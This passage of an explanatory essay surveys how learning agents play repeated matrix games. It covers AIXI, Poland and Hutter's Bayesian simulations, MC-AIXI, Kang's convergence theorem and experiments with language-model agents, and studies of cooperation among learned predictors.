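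A player who knows the rules can also combine protection with exploitation by applying multiplicative weights to strategies instead of actions. Suppose one expert is AIXI and the other is a fair coin. The side B shows in each round reveals how each expert would have done, so over 10,000 rounds the combination's average share of wins is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the better expert's. The dogmatic AIXI that showed heads forever won only a tenth of the rounds, but the combination is guaranteed an average of nearly half. The fair coin also makes the combination sometimes show tails, and its first win with tails refutes the threat that kept AIXI showing heads.

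## What simulated learners do in repeated games

AIXI is incomputable, but a program can run an agent that learns and plans in the same way with a much smaller hypothesis class. In 2005, four years before Hutter posed his question, he and Jan Poland had two such agents play each other in the paper *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*.

### A Bayesian agent with a one-round memory

Their Bayesian agent assumes that its opponent's next move depends only on what both players did in the last round. With two actions each, there are four possible last rounds, so four probabilities describe such an opponent completely. The agent starts with a uniform prior over these probabilities, so its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession. If a particular round result has occurred N times and B showed tails after n of them, the agent forecasts tails after that result with probability (n + 1)/(N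 + 2). For example, if B showed tails after three of the four rounds in which both players showed heads, the forecast is 4/6, about 67%.

To choose a move, the agent examines every sequence of moves and replies over the next eight rounds, about 65,000 in all, and updates its forecasts along each one. An agent that always looks eight rounds ahead may abandon a plan it has started, because the last round it considers moves one later each time it plays. Poland and Hutter therefore mainly report on a version that looks eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two, before starting again at eight.

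The agent doesn't know the payoffs at first. Actual losses lie between 0 and 4, but the agent allows for a loss of −16, a large gain, from any result it hasn't yet seen. This encourages it to explore.

The other learner in the simulations is the Follow or Explore algorithm, with 16 experts. Each expert is a fixed rule that picks a move for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Poland and Hutter used a variant that learns faster because it also learns from stretches in which it isn't exploring. Matches with this algorithm still needed 20,000 rounds. The Bayesian agent learns much faster, so its matches against other opponents lasted only 100 rounds, except when their results were plotted on the same graph as those of Follow or Explore. Poland and Hutter ran each match with a randomising player ten times and usually report the average.

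### Two copies at matching pennies

Both learners beat a player who alternates between heads and tails. When they play each other, the Bayesian agent wins a little more at the beginning, and then the payoffs even out. By the end of a match, each expert plays for about seven rounds at a time, so an opponent who recognised which expert was in control could do better. But the Bayesian agent's counts cover the whole match, so they combine the experts' different habits.

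If two identical Bayesian agents play, the matching player wins every round, probably because of how the agents treat unknown payoffs. If the six possible losses are equally likely, a result that an agent hasn't seen has an expected loss of −1, which is better than the 0 of a win. As long as the coins have always matched, neither agent has seen a mismatch, so both try to produce one. They also have identical records of each other's play, so they make the same forecasts. If they look only one round ahead, each shows the side that it thinks the other is less likely to show. That is the same side for both, so the coins match again, and the losing agent never learns that it would win on a mismatch.

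Once something breaks the symmetry, both agents learn to alternate, and neither earns more than the other. If both switched sides in every round, the same player would win every time, so equal payoffs require a longer or less regular pattern.

A win pays 4, so the value of the game is 2, and the average payoffs agree with it. But players can earn these payoffs with predictable play. Suppose A repeats heads, heads, tails, tails while B repeats heads, tails, tails, heads. Each player wins every second round and shows heads half the time, so the payoffs and frequencies match minimax play. Yet anyone who knew either pattern could win every round against it. The Bayesian agent is a deterministic program, so an opponent who ran a copy of it could predict every coin and also win every round. The simulation therefore shows payoff convergence at most, not policy convergence.

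The symmetry problem also occurs outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical Bayesian agents make the same move in every round and fail to learn properly. Poland and Hutter gave one of them a different search depth, but the agents still didn't learn to cooperate.

Tournaments among other learning rules show how much a player's success depends on its opponents. In *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games* (2018), Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier drew payoffs at random between −9 and 9 and had each pair of learners play for 100,000 rounds. In one tournament, a rule that switched between two learning algorithms earned 4.88 per round, while a player that kept to its minimax strategy earned 4.64. Most of these games were not zero-sum. For zero-sum games, they cite an earlier comparison in which the best learner was Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for players who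 see only their own payoffs.

### How far the result carries over to AIXI

The simulated pair reproduces the obstacle in Hutter's question. Each agent models its opponent as remembering only one round, but its own forecasts depend on counts from the whole match. Each agent's policy therefore falls outside the hypotheses that both agents use to model their opponents.

AIXI has a far larger model class than an agent with a one-round memory, so it can learn patterns that such an agent misses. Suppose B repeats heads, heads, tails, tails while A keeps showing heads. B's heads are followed equally often by heads and by tails, so the agent with a one-round memory keeps giving heads a probability of about one half. AIXI's class contains a short program for the pattern, so AIXI soon predicts every coin B shows.

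Two universal agents that know the rules of matching pennies can't settle into a repeating pattern, because they can't both learn to predict each other. Orderly play between two weak predictors is therefore poor evidence of how two strong ones would play.

Search depth is another limit. In the game of chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst result for both. Poland and Hutter included a stubborn opponent that cooperates only after its rival has defected three times in a row. The Bayesian agent gave way to this opponent, while Follow or Explore learned to dominate it.

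To find that three defections might be worthwhile, the Bayesian agent has to search an improbable branch and continue far enough for the predicted gains to outweigh the losses. The amount of search required grows exponentially with the number of defections. AIXI doesn't have this computational limit, but it can also stop exploring too early.

### Approximations of AIXI against fixed opponents

Joel Veness and colleagues describe a more capable approximation in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Their agent, MC-AIXI, replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees. Each tree forecasts the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones, and simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. Because its planning horizon is limited, its designers also made it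 explore occasionally.

The test problems included mazes, noughts and crosses against a random player, and two small zero-sum games. One was rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The other was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which good play involves bluffing at random.

The opponents in these games followed fixed policies, so the tests measured how well a learner exploits an opponent, not whether two learners reach equilibrium. Suppose an opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random. A player who always randomises breaks even. The player does better by choosing scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. This still breaks even on average in those rounds, but a third of the time the opponent wins with rock and will repeat it, so the player can win the next round with paper. Over many rounds, the player's wins exceed its losses by a quarter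 of all rounds played. This opponent remembers only one round, so MC-AIXI's model class can describe it.

Veness and colleagues prove that MC-AIXI's forecasts become accurate in environments that follow a fixed rule based on a fixed number of recent symbols. In these environments, the total squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A second copy of MC-AIXI is not such an environment, because it keeps learning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* also reports experiments with a computable approximation of its agent, which predicts the value of its actions directly instead of modelling its environment.

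### A convergence theorem for language-model agents

Language models are now the most widely used general-purpose predictors. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that agents built from them can reach Nash play without special training. Kang treats such an agent as a kind of Thompson sampler that draws hypotheses about its opponent's strategy and plays a best response to each.

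Sampling loses the agent little once the posterior is concentrated. The plan is optimal if the drawn hypothesis is correct, and a wrong draw loses at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Kang proves that, by the agent's own beliefs, its shortfall is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. With weights of 90% and 10% on two hypotheses, this is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. The posterior only has to concentrate on a group of hypotheses that make the same plans equally good, because drawing one of them instead of another doesn't lower the agent's expected payoff.

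The rest of the proof follows Kalai and Lehrer, with Norman's weaker learning requirement. With probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium. Kang proves a similar result for agents that don't know their payoffs and must learn them from noisy private rewards. An agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but may miss equilibria that depend on future rewards and punishments.

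The theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that each player considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponent, that the menu contains the opponent's actual strategy, and that the evidence eventually rules out every strategy not equivalent to it. Kang argues that the menus in the experiments meet this requirement because a wrong strategy drops out once it mispredicts a move. But eliminating wrong strategies doesn't ensure that the menu contains the right one, since a player who samples from a changing posterior may follow a more complicated policy than any of the fixed strategies listed. Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. needed a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains its own best responders, whereas Kang assumes that the opponent's strategy is included.

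The other assumption is that at least one player has a single action that earns at least its minimax payoff when the opponent plays a best response. A zero-sum game therefore qualifies only if at least one player can secure its value without randomising. This excludes rock-paper-scissors, which Kang names as an example, and matching pennies.

Sampling might not remove this restriction. A player's draws are random only while its posterior is spread over several hypotheses. If the posterior concentrates on one deterministic strategy for the opponent, the player's response usually becomes predictable too. In matching pennies, the players would therefore stop playing randomly just as they learned to predict each other.

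### Kang's experiments

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five games, none of them zero-sum. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. The other three are about running sales promotions, helping someone who may stop making an effort, and selling goods whose quality the buyer can't check.

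Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after round 200 and after each later round. The players saw all moves but could not communicate. Kang ran 20 matches for each condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

There were three ways of choosing a move. The model could answer directly, with its reasoning switched off. It could first predict the opponent's next move and then respond. Or it could name a likely strategy for the opponent, after which a planning procedure simulated possible replies and picked the best. The percentages show how often the players' moves matched the target, with the range over the five games:

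| Target | Direct answer | Predict, then respond | Sample, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium move, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set cooperative path, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium move, payoffs unknown | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Set cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

The first target is easy to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success. The direct answers scored 0% only in the game about goods of uncertain quality. Oddly, they scored 94.5% in the same game when the model wasn't given the payoffs.

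The cooperative path is a better test of planning, and the sampling agents did far better on it. But the prompt described this path and told the players to expect their opponent to follow it, so the experiment tests whether players can carry out a suggested equilibrium, not whether they would find it themselves. Much of the agents' success also came from the planning procedure, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model would reason without it.

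### Language models in zero-sum games

Other experiments do include matching pennies, where the main difficulty is randomising. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that language models struggle to give answers with required probabilities, and tests them on a single round of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. In almost the same game, presented as a contest between a start-up and an established company, the models were less likely to look for the equilibrium. They tried to guess what the opponent was thinking, and their answers changed erratically with the payoffs.

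Training can bring payoffs closer together. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) trained both players further on records of earlier games, and in matching pennies they moved towards a mixed strategy with roughly equal payoffs. As with Poland and Hutter's agents, equal payoffs alone don't show that the moves were unpredictable to an opponent.

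Copies of one model may also coordinate because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) examines this in games without communication or memory of earlier rounds. It uses matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors as controls, since coordination can't benefit both players in a zero-sum game.

### Learned predictors that train against each other

The experiment closest to the theory of universal agents uses predictors that learn from play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, based their agents on the framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent has a sequence model that predicts its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent simulates possible futures with this model and estimates the long-run reward Q(a) of each action a. It then picks a with a probability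 proportional to

p(a) e^(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the probability with which the model expects the agent to choose a, and β sets how strongly rewards count. For example, if the model considers two actions equally likely and one is worth 0.5 more, then with β = 2 the agent picks the better action about 73% of the time. The researchers then retrain the model on the new games and repeat the process.

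The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In half of their games they met another learner, and in the other half a simple player with random settings and a one-round memory, the kind of opponent that Poland and Hutter's Bayesian agent expects. No one told the agents which kind they faced. Over ten runs, they learned to cooperate. When they trained only against another learner, or knew from the start whom they faced, they ended in mutual defection.

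Weis and colleagues think the agents come to cooperate because each tries to exploit the other. Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the match. Another learner can exploit this by rewarding the agent for cooperating more than its fair share. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. To test this explanation, the researchers stopped training one adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share of the payoff. When two agents trained in this way then learned against each other, they became more cooperative.

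A zero-sum game has no cooperative outcome for such pressure to produce. The formula for choosing a move also resembles multiplicative weights, with the agent's prediction of its own behaviour in place of the weights. In matching pennies, two multiplicative-weights learners spiral away from equilibrium while their average payoffs approach the value of the game. Retraining on all earlier games makes the new agents change more slowly, which might weaken any such spiralling, but Weis and colleagues tested them only in the prisoner's dilemma.
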